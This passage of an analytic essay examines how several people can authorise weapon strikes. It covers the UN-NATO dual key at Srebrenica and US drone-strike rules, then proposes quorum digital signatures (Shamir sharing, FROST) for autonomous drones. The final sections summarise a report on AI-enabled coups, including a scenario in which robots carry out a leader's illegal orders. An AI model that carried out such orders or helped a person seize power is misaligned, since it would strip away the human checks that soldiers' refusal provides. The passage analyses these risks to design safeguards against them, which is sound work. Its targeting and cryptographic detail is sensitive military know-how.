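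On 16 April a Serb missile brought down a NATO aircraft at Goražde. NATO commanders complained that the UN had asked the pilot to make several passes to confirm that a tank was attacking. NATO's southern commander told the UN that he would now approve attacks only on strategic targets, not tactical ones. Most later criticism fell on the UN, but NATO had also used its veto under the dual-key arrangement to refuse attacks.

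A key-holder could also limit the scope of a strike. In November 1994 NATO wanted to disable the whole of Udbina airfield, because Serb aircraft flew from there to attack Bihać. The UN agreed to an attack on the runway but insisted that NATO not attack the aircraft.

Taking hostages gave the Serbs leverage over the UN's use of its key. In documents published by the National Security Archive, General Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Bosnia, pointed out that the Serbs seized UN personnel partly to prevent further strikes. They could do little to NATO's pilots, but they could easily reach the peacekeepers, and the officials responsible for those peacekeepers held the second key.

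By July 1995 a request from the Dutch battalion in Srebrenica had to pass through UN headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb. In Zagreb the UN's overall military chief, the Force Commander, advised its civilian head, Special Representative Yasushi Akashi. The main requests that Annan traced in the United Nations report fared as follows:

| Request in 1995 | How far it went | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
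| 3 June | Stopped before Zagreb | Officers discouraged it while the Serbs still held hundreds of hostages, and the Dutch lost an observation post |
| 6 July | Tuzla approved it, Sarajevo did not | The chief of staff in Sarajevo thought the rules allowed air power only as a last resort |
| 8 July | Sarajevo | The same officer preferred to withdraw the soldiers under attack |
| 10 July, evening | Tuzla and Sarajevo approved it | The Force Commander put it off until morning, citing darkness |
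| 11 July, morning | All levels approved it | Akashi agreed at 12:17, and two aircraft dropped two bombs at about 14:40, after the town had fallen |

In those last days the refusals came from the UN side, often from officers who did not formally hold the UN's key, and not from NATO, which had agreed on 9 July to have aircraft ready the next morning. Akashi could not reconsider the early requests because he did not know about them. On 9 July an aide told him that none had reached Zagreb, which was true only because UN staff in Sarajevo had turned them down. The next day a UN official briefed the Security Council without mentioning them.

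Headquarters in Zagreb had held a written request since 9 July and treated it as a standing one, which Akashi could approve once somebody reported a renewed attack and updated the targets. On the morning of 11 July, the Dutch soldiers waited in their bunkers for bombing that they thought would begin automatically at about 07:00, while headquarters waited for them to report an attack. The aircraft had been in the air since 06:00 and had to leave for Italy to refuel. A new request was then delayed for about half an hour on its way through Tuzla. Accounts conflict on whether an officer found it incomplete, it was on the wrong form, or the fax line had failed. The new request should not have been needed, because Akashi eventually signed the one from 9 July.

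After the two bombs fell, the Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the refugees. The attack had required approval at every level from Tuzla upwards, but Akashi called off the aircraft after a single telephone call from the Dutch defence minister asking for a halt.

Bosnian Serb forces then murdered thousands of men and boys from the town. In November 1999 the Red Cross still listed 7,336 people from Srebrenica as missing. Former decision-makers at a 2015 conference agreed that the cumbersome dual key had hampered an effective response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015). RFE/RL reported that the UN official David Harland thought the failure to use air power contributed "very largely" to the fall of the town and the massacre, and that he blamed the UN force's command structure.

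The timing supports them. Serb documents suggest that the attackers began with limited aims and decided to take the whole enclave only after advancing more easily than expected. If so, the refusals of 6 and 8 July probably did more damage than the confusion on 11 July, when the Serbs were already at the edge of the town.

The dual key made refusal easy and hard to trace, but it was only part of the cause. Annan admits in the United Nations report that officials were reluctant to bomb because they expected reprisals against peacekeepers and feared for the delivery of aid. A single UN commander with sole authority and the same fears might also have refused. The Dutch commander had doubts too. On 9 July he advised against using air support in every possible way, and late on the 10th he did not think it would be useful that night.

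### One key-holder fewer

The procedure changed within two weeks. On 25 July NATO's council authorised air strikes to defend Goražde whenever NATO and UN military commanders jointly judged them necessary, and on 1 August it extended this to the other remaining safe areas. Akashi worried that strikes would become automatic, but the Secretary-General backed NATO's decision and transferred the UN's authority to approve strikes from Akashi to the Force Commander, a soldier. Both organisations still had to agree, but each request went through fewer people.

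On 28 August a mortar round killed 37 people at a market in Sarajevo. The Force Commander was away on personal business, so his key had passed to Smith. Smith wanted air strikes, but he waited for a UN detachment to leave Serb-held territory and hid his intentions from the Serb commander so that the Serbs would not seize the detachment. He turned his key at about 20:00, about nine hours after the attack, without consulting his UN superiors or the governments whose troops he led. NATO's southern commander agreed, and the bombing began at 03:00 on 30 August.

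Annan judges in the United Nations report that this decisive action helped to end the war. But it was taken with less oversight from UN headquarters, which learned of the decision six hours late and had not yet seen confirmation of who had fired the mortar, although UN investigators in Sarajevo considered the evidence clear. It also depended partly on luck, because the absent Force Commander had been far more cautious about air power than Smith, and the same two-key rule might have led to another refusal if he had been present.

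### Approving drone strikes outside war zones

American rules for drone strikes on terrorism suspects divided the decision among departments of the US government. President Obama's version appears in the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013). The American Civil Liberties Union forced the release of a redacted text in 2016. Just Security's *The Presidential Policy Guidance for targeting and capture* explained that the rules did not apply in what the administration called areas of active hostilities, which that year meant Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

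Before an agency could carry out strikes, it needed an operational plan that stated the objectives, how long the authority would last, its basis in international law, which aircraft and surveillance the agency could use, and the conditions that every strike must meet. Lawyers reviewed the plan, senior officials from several departments commented on it, and the president decided whether to approve it. This plan is the existing document closest in content to the authorisation order, although people, not software, carried it out.

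Adding a named person to the list of targets required a second round of review. The agency wrote a profile of the suspect that had to note gaps and contradictions in the intelligence, and the National Counterterrorism Center made its own assessment. Government lawyers checked whether the killing would be lawful. The deputy heads of the main security departments then considered whether the suspect met the standard, whether something short of killing would remove the threat, and how a strike would affect wider American interests.

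If the heads of the relevant departments all agreed, the head of the nominating agency could personally approve the killing after making sure the president knew. If they disagreed and the agency still wanted to proceed, or if the suspect was American, the president decided. A dissenting secretary of state could therefore take the decision away from the CIA or the Pentagon, but could not prevent the strike if the president approved it.

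These approvals alone did not authorise a strike. Except in extraordinary circumstances, there had to be "near certainty" at the time of the strike that the right person was there and that no non-combatant would be hurt. Capture also had to be unfeasible. After a strike, the agency had 48 hours to report the results, including any civilian harm. Officials reviewed the list of targets every year.

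The White House also allowed strikes on targets other than named individuals, such as vehicle bombs and explosives stores. For these, the president approved a plan that described the types of target, and the agency chose particular targets through its own internal process. Human operators still looked for each target.

The many reviewers were meant to check the errors and enthusiasm of the agency that proposed a strike, but they could not catch an error that everyone shared. In January 2015 an American strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan-Pakistani border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Hundreds of hours of surveillance had revealed no sign of them, and the White House said afterwards that the strike had followed its rules.

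If a fleeting opportunity did not fit the approved plan, the agency's lawyers reviewed the proposal, other departments gave their views as time allowed, and the president decided. In 1995 the UN had dealt with the need for speed by moving authority down to a commander, whereas the Americans dropped some of the consultation but sent the decision up to the president. The American approach works only while such cases are rare enough for one president to handle.

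The president also had to approve any exception to the near-certainty standard for civilians. In ordinary wars, American forces have long required approval from higher-ranking officers for strikes expected to kill more civilians. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval if they expected more than 30 civilian deaths. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who ran the air campaign, said afterwards that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them. The rule may still have prevented some strikes if commanders held back proposals they expected Rumsfeld to reject. Otherwise, it added a signature without preventing any strikes.

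Later presidents rewrote the drone rules repeatedly. Under President Trump, guidance from the White House (2017) replaced Obama's and let commanders choose individual targets within plans for each country, without sending every name to Washington. Under President Biden, the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* reversed much of this. It returned the choice of named suspects to Washington and required the president to approve most of them personally, a stricter rule than Obama's. Congress received only a report of the change, the White House's *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022). In February 2025, according to press reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth loosened the limits again and gave commanders wider authority over strikes. The number of people who had to agree thus depended on who was in office.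 A new president can change such rules by signing a memorandum, which is much easier than re-engineering an arsenal to remove its coded locks.

### Authentication, consent and veto

The second person in these cases had one of three jobs: authentication, consent or veto. Authentication means confirming that an order is genuine and comes from someone entitled to give it. Under a consent rule, nothing can happen until a person who is free to refuse on the merits agrees. Under a veto rule, the action goes ahead unless a person stops it. If that person is asleep, out of contact or undecided, their silence blocks the action under a consent rule but permits it under a veto rule.

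A missile crew authenticates the president's order but has no say in whether it is justified, and the Air Force faulted Hering for asking for one. When a single launch centre sends a launch command, the other centres can veto it, but the launch goes ahead after a delay if they do nothing. Launching a Thor missile required the consent of two governments, and the officers with the keys only passed on their governments' decisions. The Bosnian dual key also required consent, so lost messages and slow headquarters had the same effect as a refusal. Obama's department heads could neither withhold consent nor veto, because their objection only sent the decision to the president.

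The five signatories of an authorisation order could hold any of these powers. If they only confirm that the general's order is authentic, they protect against forgery and impersonation, but a reckless general can still send the weapon wherever he likes. If their consent is required, they need to see the evidence, have time to read it and be able to refuse without losing their careers. Requiring all five to consent is a poor rule for stopping an attack. If a bus full of civilians drives up to the target after launch, whoever sees it first should be able to call off the weapon without finding the other four.

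## How a quorum of digital signatures would authorise an attack

A consent rule can restrain a weapon only if the weapon can verify that the right people approved its order. Digital signatures could provide that proof. No published source describes the whole procedure for a conventional weapon, so the illustration below combines parts that exist elsewhere. It uses the earlier invented attack by 20 drones on armoured vehicles and assumes a quorum of any three of five signatories.

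### From draft to release

At 12:30 the brigade staff draft the authorisation order. They send all five signatories the same file, which holds the order, the time-stamped images it is based on, the legal adviser's opinion and any doubts the analysts raised. The signatories read it on separate devices and cannot see each other's decisions until they have made their own.

Each device has to display exactly the data it is about to sign, or people can be tricked into signing something else. This happened in February 2025, when thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The thieves had altered the web page on which the signatories reviewed transfers. The page showed a routine transfer, but the signatories were putting genuine signatures on data that gave the thieves control of the funds.

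A signatory who agrees with the order signs it. A signature covers one exact text, so a signatory who wants the tractor repair yard left out cannot add a note saying so. The staff must issue a new draft, and anyone who has already signed must sign again. This takes time, but it ensures that all three signatories approve the same attack.

Refusals should be recorded too. A drone would receive the same three signatures whether the other two signatories were asleep or had refused in alarm. The staff could also resubmit a rejected order with small changes until three people happened to agree. A log of every draft and refusal, open to all five signatories, would make this harder. In Bosnia, the top headquarters had no record of requests that UN officers had turned down at lower headquarters.

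Once the order has three signatures, the staff transmit it to the drones. On each drone, an enforcement layer separate from the targeting software checks that the signatures come from three different signatories, that the order names this drone and that the order is still valid. If all three checks pass, the enforcement layer unlocks the warhead within the order's limits. The drone still has to find a target before it can attack.

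The authority expires when the time window closes or the permitted engagements run out. Before then, any one of the five could revoke it. A revocation must also be signed, or an enemy could ground the drones with a forged one. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute points out that restoring a weapon's authority needs a rule too. Here, restoring it could require a new order and a new quorum, so that no single officer could undo a colleague's decision to stop. A revocation has no effect if it cannot reach the drone, which is a reason to keep the time window short.

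### What the order would contain

The order needs at least seven fields, each of which guards against a different error. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Armoured vehicles that match profile 12 | An attack on a lorry or a tractor |
| Area | The square, without the town or the two kilometres nearest the border | An attack on the right kind of object in the wrong place |
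| Time window | 14:00 to 16:00 | Attacks that continue after the situation has changed |
| Number of engagements | 12, one for each of 12 named drones | A limited approval that grows into a campaign |
| Civilian-harm limit | No attack if the drone detects anyone on foot within 100 metres | A hit on the right vehicle at too high a cost to bystanders |
| Serial number | 0417 | Reuse of an old order |
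| Expiry | Void unless the drone accepts it by 13:45 | A delayed order that takes effect when its evidence is out of date |

The target class is hard to specify because people approve the words "armoured vehicles", but a drone applies a stored profile and a threshold for how close a match must be. If engineers updated the profile after people had signed, the order's meaning would change even though its wording had not. The order should therefore identify the exact version of the profile and the threshold. Even a precise order does not fulfil the duty, which Sari describes, to verify each particular vehicle.

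Limiting the number of engagements raises a problem also found in digital money, where a person might spend the same coin twice. Suppose the order permitted 12 attacks by any of the 20 drones. A drone out of contact could not know how many attacks the others had made, so all 20 might attack. The order can prevent this by assigning one attack in advance to each of 12 named drones, leaving the other eight to scout or stay on the ground. Some attacks may then go unused, because a drone that finds nothing cannot pass its permission to attack to one that finds two vehicles.

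Commanders usually express a civilian-harm limit as an expected number of deaths, such as the 30 that required Rumsfeld's approval in 2003. A small drone cannot reliably estimate that number. The limit in the invented example is in metres because the drone can detect people in the open and measure a distance. It will still miss a family inside a house or a driver inside a van. Most of the protection has to come from the limits on area and hours, which people choose with better information than the drone will have.

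The drone stores the serial numbers it has accepted and rejects any repeat, so an enemy who records the radio message cannot send it again the next day. A drone that was switched off the first time would have no record of the serial number, but it would still reject the message as expired, provided its clock was right.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature depends on a pair of numbers. The signatory keeps one, the private key, secret on a device such as a smart card. Anyone may have the other, the public key. The device computes the signature from the private key and the text of the order. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that text, but cannot use that key to produce a signature. If somebody changes a single digit in the boundary of the square, the check fails.

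In a multi-signature scheme, the drone stores the five signatories' public keys and accepts an order that carries valid signatures from any three of them. Three signatures from the same key count as one. The drone stores no secrets, so an enemy who captures it learns nothing that would help forge an order. Each signature approves only one order, unlike the code for a nuclear weapon's lock, which opens the weapon whatever its target.

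Checking a signature shows only that someone used a particular key to sign a particular text. It doesn't show whether the key's owner was the person holding the card, whether they read the file or felt free to refuse, or whether a tank in a photograph is a cardboard decoy.

### Splitting one key among several people

The signatories could hold shares of a single key instead of five separate keys. The idea comes from Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which opens with an older puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their papers so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

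Shamir replaced the padlocks with a polynomial, a curve whose formula adds up powers of *x*. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and *m* points determine a polynomial of degree *m* − 1. The secret is the height of the curve at *x* = 0, and each person receives a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any *m* people can reconstruct the curve and read off the secret. With *m* − 1 points, every possible secret remains equally likely.

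A 2-of-3 scheme with small numbers shows how any two people can recover a key that one person cannot. The secret key is 7, and a dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The arithmetic wraps around at 11, like a clock with 11 hours, so 13 becomes 2 and 16 becomes 5. Anna receives f(1) = 10, Ben receives f(2) = 2 and Carla receives f(3) = 5. Anna and Ben can compare points and find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which wraps around to 3. Subtracting 3 from Anna's 10 gives f(0) = 7, the key. Anna cannot work out the key alone, because exactly one line passes through her point and each possible key from 0 to 10. Real schemes use the same arithmetic with a prime number dozens of digits long in place of 11.

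A 3-of-5 scheme uses five points on a parabola as shares, one for each person. If two shares were destroyed and an enemy had copied two of the other three, the holders could still recover the secret but the enemy could not. Any three people can act, or block action by refusing. Shamir noted that the choice of *m*, the number of shares required, and *n*, the total number, sets how large a majority can act and how large a minority can stop it.

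He also allowed senior people to hold more shares. In his example of a company whose cheques need three shares to sign, the president holds three and can sign alone. If an army gave its general three shares in the same way, the general could authorise an attack alone, and the drone could not detect that only one person had approved it.

A key split into shares is vulnerable when it is used, because the shares must be combined before anyone can sign. Shamir imagined a machine that reads three executives' magnetic cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Anyone who tampered with that machine could keep a copy of the key and sign alone from then on.

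### Signing without assembling the key

In a threshold signature scheme, the holders of the key shares produce a signature together, and the whole key never exists in one place. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) fully specifies one such scheme. It was published as RFC 9591, in the series that also contains the internet's technical standards, but FROST is not a standard.

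Signing takes two rounds of messages. A coordinator, which can be an ordinary server, passes them between the signatories' devices.

1. Each device generates secret random numbers for one use only and sends the coordinator a public commitment to them.
2. The coordinator sends each device the order and the full list of commitments. Each device turns these into a number called the challenge, which depends on every character of the order. It then uses the challenge, its random numbers and its key share to compute a share of the signature.

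The coordinator adds up the shares, and the total is the finished signature. In simplified form, signatory *i* computes

z_i = r_i + λ_i × s_i × c

where r_i comes from the one-time random numbers, s_i is the key share, c is the challenge and λ_i is a weight that depends on who is taking part.

The earlier numbers show why the addition works. When Anna and Ben sign together, her weight is 2 and his is −1. These weights combine their key shares, 10 and 2, into the complete key, since 2 × 10 − 1 × 2 = 18, which is 7 on the 11-hour clock. Let the challenge be 4. Anna's key part is 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, or 3 on the clock, and Ben's is −1 × 2 × 4 = −8, also 3. They add up to 6, the same result the complete key would give, since 7 × 4 = 28, or 6 on the clock. Neither of them has to learn the complete key. The random numbers disguise each part as it crosses the network, and a device that used the same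 ones twice could expose its key share.

The drone then needs only one public key, and it checks the result as it would check one person's signature. If the quorum is three out of five, the coordinator cannot forge a signature even with the help of two dishonest signatories. But the coordinator chooses the text that goes out for signing, so Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants check what they receive to avoid becoming "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". For an authorisation order, this check requires a person to read the file before signing.

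FROST is also easy to stall. The coordinator has to fix the group of signers before the second round, and everyone in that group must finish. If one of them goes silent or sends a faulty share, the coordinator must start again with a different group, though it can identify who sent a faulty share. A sensible force would ask all five people first and run the protocol only among the devices of the first three to agree. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) lists a variant that makes this easier, because the signers need not all be online at once until the final step.

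If a single dealer creates the key shares, that dealer briefly knows the whole key and could sign any order alone. The participants can avoid this by generating the key jointly. Separate keys also avoid the problem, because each signatory makes a key pair and hands over only the public half.

### Which scheme reveals who signed

After a wrong attack, investigators will want to know who approved it. In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, Boneh and Komlo sort quorum schemes by whether the finished signature reveals who signed. (They call all of these schemes "threshold signatures", including those with separate keys.) In a private scheme, such as FROST, the signature reveals nothing about who took part. In an accountable scheme it identifies every signer, and the simplest version attaches the separate signatures one after another, as Bitcoin's multi-signature transactions do.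 Their example of the need for accountability is a bank that requires three of five executives to approve a transfer and wants to know which three did so if the transfer proves fraudulent.

A force that used FROST could ask the coordinator to log who took part, but the log would be weaker evidence than it seems. Any three holders of a 3-of-5 key can pool their points, work out the parabola and compute the other two people's shares. In the small example, Anna and Ben can calculate that Carla's share is 5 and then create a record in which she appears to have signed. If each person had a separate key, Carla's colleagues could not produce her signature even if they all worked together.

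Privacy still has military uses. An enemy who intercepted orders with named signatures would learn which officers to kill, bribe or blackmail. Boneh and Komlo propose a compromise in which outsiders learn nothing about the signers, but the holder of a secret tracing key can identify them. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2024) criticises the design for relying on an honest combiner, which assembles the signature, and an honest tracer. The tracer's honesty matters a good deal here, since the tracer would probably work for the armed force under investigation.

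Five signatories can get most of the benefit more simply by attaching separate signatures under key numbers instead of names, while an inspector outside the chain of command keeps the list that links numbers to people. An enemy would still see that key 3 signed yesterday and today, unless the orders were encrypted in transit.

The usual argument for threshold signatures is that they save space. *Asynchronous BFT Asset Transfer* (2024), a paper on digital payments, explains that the total length of separate signatures grows with the number of signers, while a threshold signature stays the same length. The saving is large for a payment network with hundreds of participants. With three signatories using Ed25519, a common type of signature, separate signatures take 192 bytes instead of 64, and even a poor radio link can carry 192 bytes.

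Staff changes are a better argument for Shamir's scheme. When a signatory leaves, a force using separate signatures must update the list of keys in every weapon, including those in storage. Under Shamir's scheme, the force could draw a new curve through the same secret and issue new shares without touching the weapons. But three people who had kept their old shares could still sign together, so the force would have to either trust them to destroy those shares or change the weapons' key. For a small quorum whose members must answer for what they approve, separate signatures are the better choice.

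### What exists already

No fielded conventional weapon is publicly known to require a multi-signature or threshold signature before it attacks. A secret programme could exist. The published designs either serve other purposes or lack a quorum.

The proposal closest in purpose is Musandu's coded-key protocol for activating lethal autonomous weapons, in *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), which included locks for weapons that malfunction and a way to deactivate them when hostilities end. Work on civilian drones has concentrated on the more basic problem of checking that a command comes from the real operator. According to *Securing Fleets of Consumer Drones at Low Cost* (2019), the protocols that carried such commands were usually unprotected at the time, although one add-on used Ed25519 signatures. *BETA-UAV* (2024) includes a threshold multi-signature in a system for establishing drones' identities,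 not for releasing weapons.

*Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (Wright, Abadi and Puthoor, 2026) describes the nearest technical match, a search-and-rescue swarm. The drones sweep a wide area quickly and report likely locations. Human controllers review the reports and decide whether to send the whole swarm for a slower search, and several of them sign the instruction. An instruction to attack instead of search would be close to the authorisation order, though the consequences of a mistake would be far worse.

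They also timed quorum signatures on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer of the kind a drone could carry. The signatures used a threshold version of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break FROST, which is a drawback for weapons that may stay in service for decades. Each signer's device needed about 6 milliseconds for a 2-of-3 signature, 44 for 3-of-5 and 560 for 5-of-6.

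Wright and colleagues' own schemes do not rely on any mathematical problem that a better computer might solve. With 20 receiving drones and a trusted dealer, each controller took about 45 milliseconds to sign and each drone took about 145 to check. But the signatures are large. At the setting they tested, each controller's part contains 40,000 check values for a swarm of 20, which would come to about 1.3 megabytes if each value were 32 bytes long, a reasonable size for this purpose. The keys also work only once, so the force would have to supply the drones with new ones through secure channels before another order.

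Even the slowest of these calculations takes little more than half a second, so people would cause nearly all the delay in a signed order.

### How a quorum changes the error rate

A quorum can fail by approving an attack it should refuse or by blocking one it should approve. Simple arithmetic shows the trade-off, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured how often either failure would occur in such a scheme.

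Suppose each signatory independently approves a wrong attack with probability *p* = 0.1. A 2-of-2 rule lets it through only if both make the mistake, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Under 2-of-3 there are three ways for exactly two to be wrong and one way for all three, so the probability is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The general formula adds the probabilities of *m*, *m* + 1 and so on up to *n* mistaken approvals:

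P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k = m to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*.

Suppose also that each signatory fails to approve a proper attack with probability 0.1, whether through excessive caution or a dead battery. A proper attack then does not go ahead if fewer than *m* signatories approve it.

| Quorum | Wrong attack approved | Proper attack stopped | Wrong attack approved when half of all cases mislead everyone alike | Average wait |
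|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | T |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.055 | 1.5T |
| 2-of-3 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.064 | 0.83T |
| 3-of-5 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.78T |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 | 0.050 | 2.28T |

Requiring every signatory to agree is very safe against wrong attacks but stops many proper ones. A quorum with spare signatories can stop far fewer. Requiring three of five signatures is slightly better than requiring two of two at refusing wrong attacks, and about twenty times less likely to stop a proper one.

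Much of that advantage depends on the signatories making their mistakes independently. Five people who look at the same misleading image tend to make the same mistake. Suppose that in half of all cases there is a 0.1 probability that everyone is fooled, and otherwise nobody is. The 2-of-3 rate is then the average of 0.1 for these cases and 0.028 for the independent ones, which is 0.064. No quorum, however large, can bring the rate below 0.05, because extra signatories don't help when everyone is fooled.

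If staff propose 100 attacks a day and ten of them are wrong, one approver would let through one wrong attack a day. A 3-of-5 quorum would let one through about every 12 days if the approvers' errors were independent, but about every two days if they shared errors in half the cases. The quorum would still be an improvement on one person, but a much smaller one than people might expect from a requirement for three signatures.

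People may also check less carefully when they know that others are checking. If being in a 2-of-3 quorum raised each person's error rate from 0.1 to 0.2, the group would approve a wrong attack with probability 0.104, slightly higher than the 0.1 for one careful officer deciding alone. Experiments are needed to measure how much real groups share errors or relax their checks.

### Waiting and workload

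The last column of the table depends on how quickly people answer. It assumes that the staff ask everyone at once and that response times follow an exponential distribution with mean *T*, in which many answers come quickly and a few come very late. The average wait for the *m*th answer out of *n* is

T × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − m + 1))

For a 3-of-5 quorum, the average wait is T × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3), or 0.78T, where T is one approver's average response time. Three people can be quicker than one because the staff wait only for the fastest three of the five. If the average response time is three minutes, a single approver takes three minutes on average, a 2-of-2 quorum takes four and a half, and a 3-of-5 quorum takes about two minutes and 20 seconds.

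The exponential distribution makes large quorums look faster than they would be, because it allows some people to answer almost instantly. Nobody can read a target file in five seconds, and a scheme that rewarded answers that fast would be dangerous. If everyone needs at least two minutes to read and another minute on average to respond, the 3-of-5 wait rises to about two minutes and 47 seconds, only 13 seconds quicker than one person. The formula also assumes that everybody approves, whereas a refusal or an absence means waiting for someone slower.

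Getting signatures faster takes more staff time. If a force carries out 100 engagements a day and three signatories spend three minutes on each, the work takes 900 minutes, or 15 person-hours. A 3-of-5 quorum responds faster, but staff have to interrupt all five signatories, which raises the total to 25 person-hours if everyone reads every file. The work would also come in bursts. If ten vehicles left the wood within a minute, each signatory would have half an hour of reading to do, and the vehicles would be gone long before the signatories finished.

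*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, describes field studies of robot swarms by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One person could supervise 100 assorted air and ground robots, but the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. These supervisors were directing the robots and did not have to judge whether each of 100 attacks was lawful.

Approving a class of targets reduces the number of decisions. If each order covered 20 engagements, the same 100 engagements would need five orders a day. Three signatories could spend half an hour on each order, ten times as long as before, and use 7.5 person-hours in total, half the earlier figure. However, a mistaken order could lead to 20 wrong attacks before anybody revoked it, compared with one for a mistaken approval of a single engagement.

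## Who should hold the keys

The protection a quorum provides depends heavily on who the five signatories are, although quorum calculations treat them as interchangeable. Three officers on the same brigade staff might notice that the supposed target in a photograph is a tractor. They are much less likely to refuse a general who controls their careers, and if the general is planning a coup, they may be part of it. An armed force choosing its signatories has to decide whether it most fears an honest mistake, an officer acting without authority, an unlawful order from above or a leader who uses the weapons to seize power.

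### The candidates

No weapon in service offers a model, so the entries below are rough estimates for the invented attack by 20 drones.

| Signatory | Main danger addressed | Likely delay | Knowledge of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone operator | Mistake | Minutes | Sees the drones' pictures but little of the wider plan |
| Brigade commander | Mistake, rogue operator | Minutes | Knows the plan and the ground |
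| Legal adviser | Unlawful order | Minutes, if already at headquarters | Knows the law but depends on others for the facts |
| Officer from another service | Rogue commander | Up to an hour | Can judge the file but does not know the area |
| Defence ministry official | Officers who exceed policy or plot a coup | Hours, unless on duty | Knows the political risks but not the ground |
| Legislature's delegate | Seizure of power by the government | Hours or days | Depends entirely on the file |
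| Ally | Seizure of power, a wider war | Hours or days | Has its own intelligence and its own interests |

The operator and the commander know the most, but they work from the same images and are likely to make the same mistakes. The operator is also the commander's subordinate, so the operator's signature protects against the commander's error only if the operator can safely refuse to sign.

Legal advisers can already object to an attack, but commanders may overrule them. If an adviser's signature were required, the attack could not go ahead without the adviser's consent. The commander might then treat the signature as proof that the attack is lawful and think less about whether it is.

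An air force officer does not depend on an army brigade commander for promotion, and plotters would have to recruit from two services instead of one. But services compete for money and credit, so the officer might refuse because aircraft could do the job instead. A ministry official is better placed to consider the neutral border, though distance from the battlefield can make approval a formality, as it may have been when Rumsfeld reviewed high-casualty strikes in Iraq.

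An ally's representative is the most independent of these signatories because a leader cannot dismiss them. But few governments would let a foreign state block their defence, and the dual key in Bosnia showed how a partner's fear for its own soldiers can determine whether force is used.

### Keeping one commander in charge

Armed forces try to put each operation under a single commander, so that units do not receive conflicting orders and one person answers for the result. A plain 3-of-5 quorum violates this principle, which is called unity of command. Suppose the five signatories are the operator, the commander, the legal adviser, an air force officer and a ministry official. Four of the ten possible groups of three leave out the commander, and any of those four groups could send the brigade's drones into an attack that the commander opposes.

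Another of the ten groups consists of the operator, the commander and the adviser, who all work at the brigade. This group would give little protection against a rogue commander.

A better rule would require the commander's signature and two others, at least one of them from outside the brigade. Five combinations of signatories satisfy this rule. The other signatories could then stop an attack but could not start one without the commander, who would still direct the operation. The drones could check that the rule had been met if each person signed with a separate key.

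Critics could still object that a commander who needs permission is not really in command. Commanders already need permission for many strikes, but it comes from superiors who share responsibility for the operation. An adviser or ministry official who blocks the attack is not held responsible if the enemy brigade then reaches the river. Recording each refusal with its reasons would make them partly accountable. The rule also makes the commander indispensable, so the force would have to name a deputy whose key counts if the commander is killed or out of contact.

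### Soldiers' refusal and the coup argument

The main argument for signatories outside the armed forces is that they could help prevent a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, sets out the danger in detail. Anyone who wants to seize a country by force today needs soldiers to cooperate. In mature democracies, most soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so coup attempts are rare. If robots replaced the soldiers and obeyed one person, that person could carry out a coup without human support. The army would not have to be fully automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

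South Korea offers a recent example of the check that robots would remove. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have lawmakers dragged out and that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving the order. The lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours of its declaration.

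Forethought describes how a democracy might build an army loyal to one person without setting out to. In its scenario, tension with a rival power creates pressure to deploy robots quickly. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots carry out his illegal orders.

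The argument is a forecast that depends on machines far more capable than those of 2025 being deployed widely enough to replace soldiers. Twenty drones with one warhead each could not hold a capital. Soldiers outside stable democracies may also be a weaker safeguard than the argument implies. Forethought itself counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and in all of them human soldiers could have refused to take part.

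### What Forethought recommends

Forethought wants military command structures in which no single person can control enough AI systems to stage a coup. It suggests two ways to do this and calls its recommendations preliminary. In one, which keeps the existing chain of command, junior officers would each control a small group of autonomous weapons, and a general could direct a large force only through these officers.

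The other lets large groups of weapons act together, but only on orders that several people have approved. Larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. This is close to multi-signature authorisation, but Forethought does not propose a number of approvers or any use of digital signatures, and it identifies the approvers only as high-ranking officials.

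The first option preserves more of the old safeguard. If an army divided 10,000 robots into groups of 20, a general who wanted to use them all would need the cooperation of 500 junior officers. With a 3-of-5 quorum over the whole force, the general would need three signatures. A quorum is therefore a much weaker safeguard than an army of soldiers who could each refuse, although it is much better than obedience to one person. However, the first option slows coordination, and faster coordination is part of what armies hope to gain from autonomous weapons.

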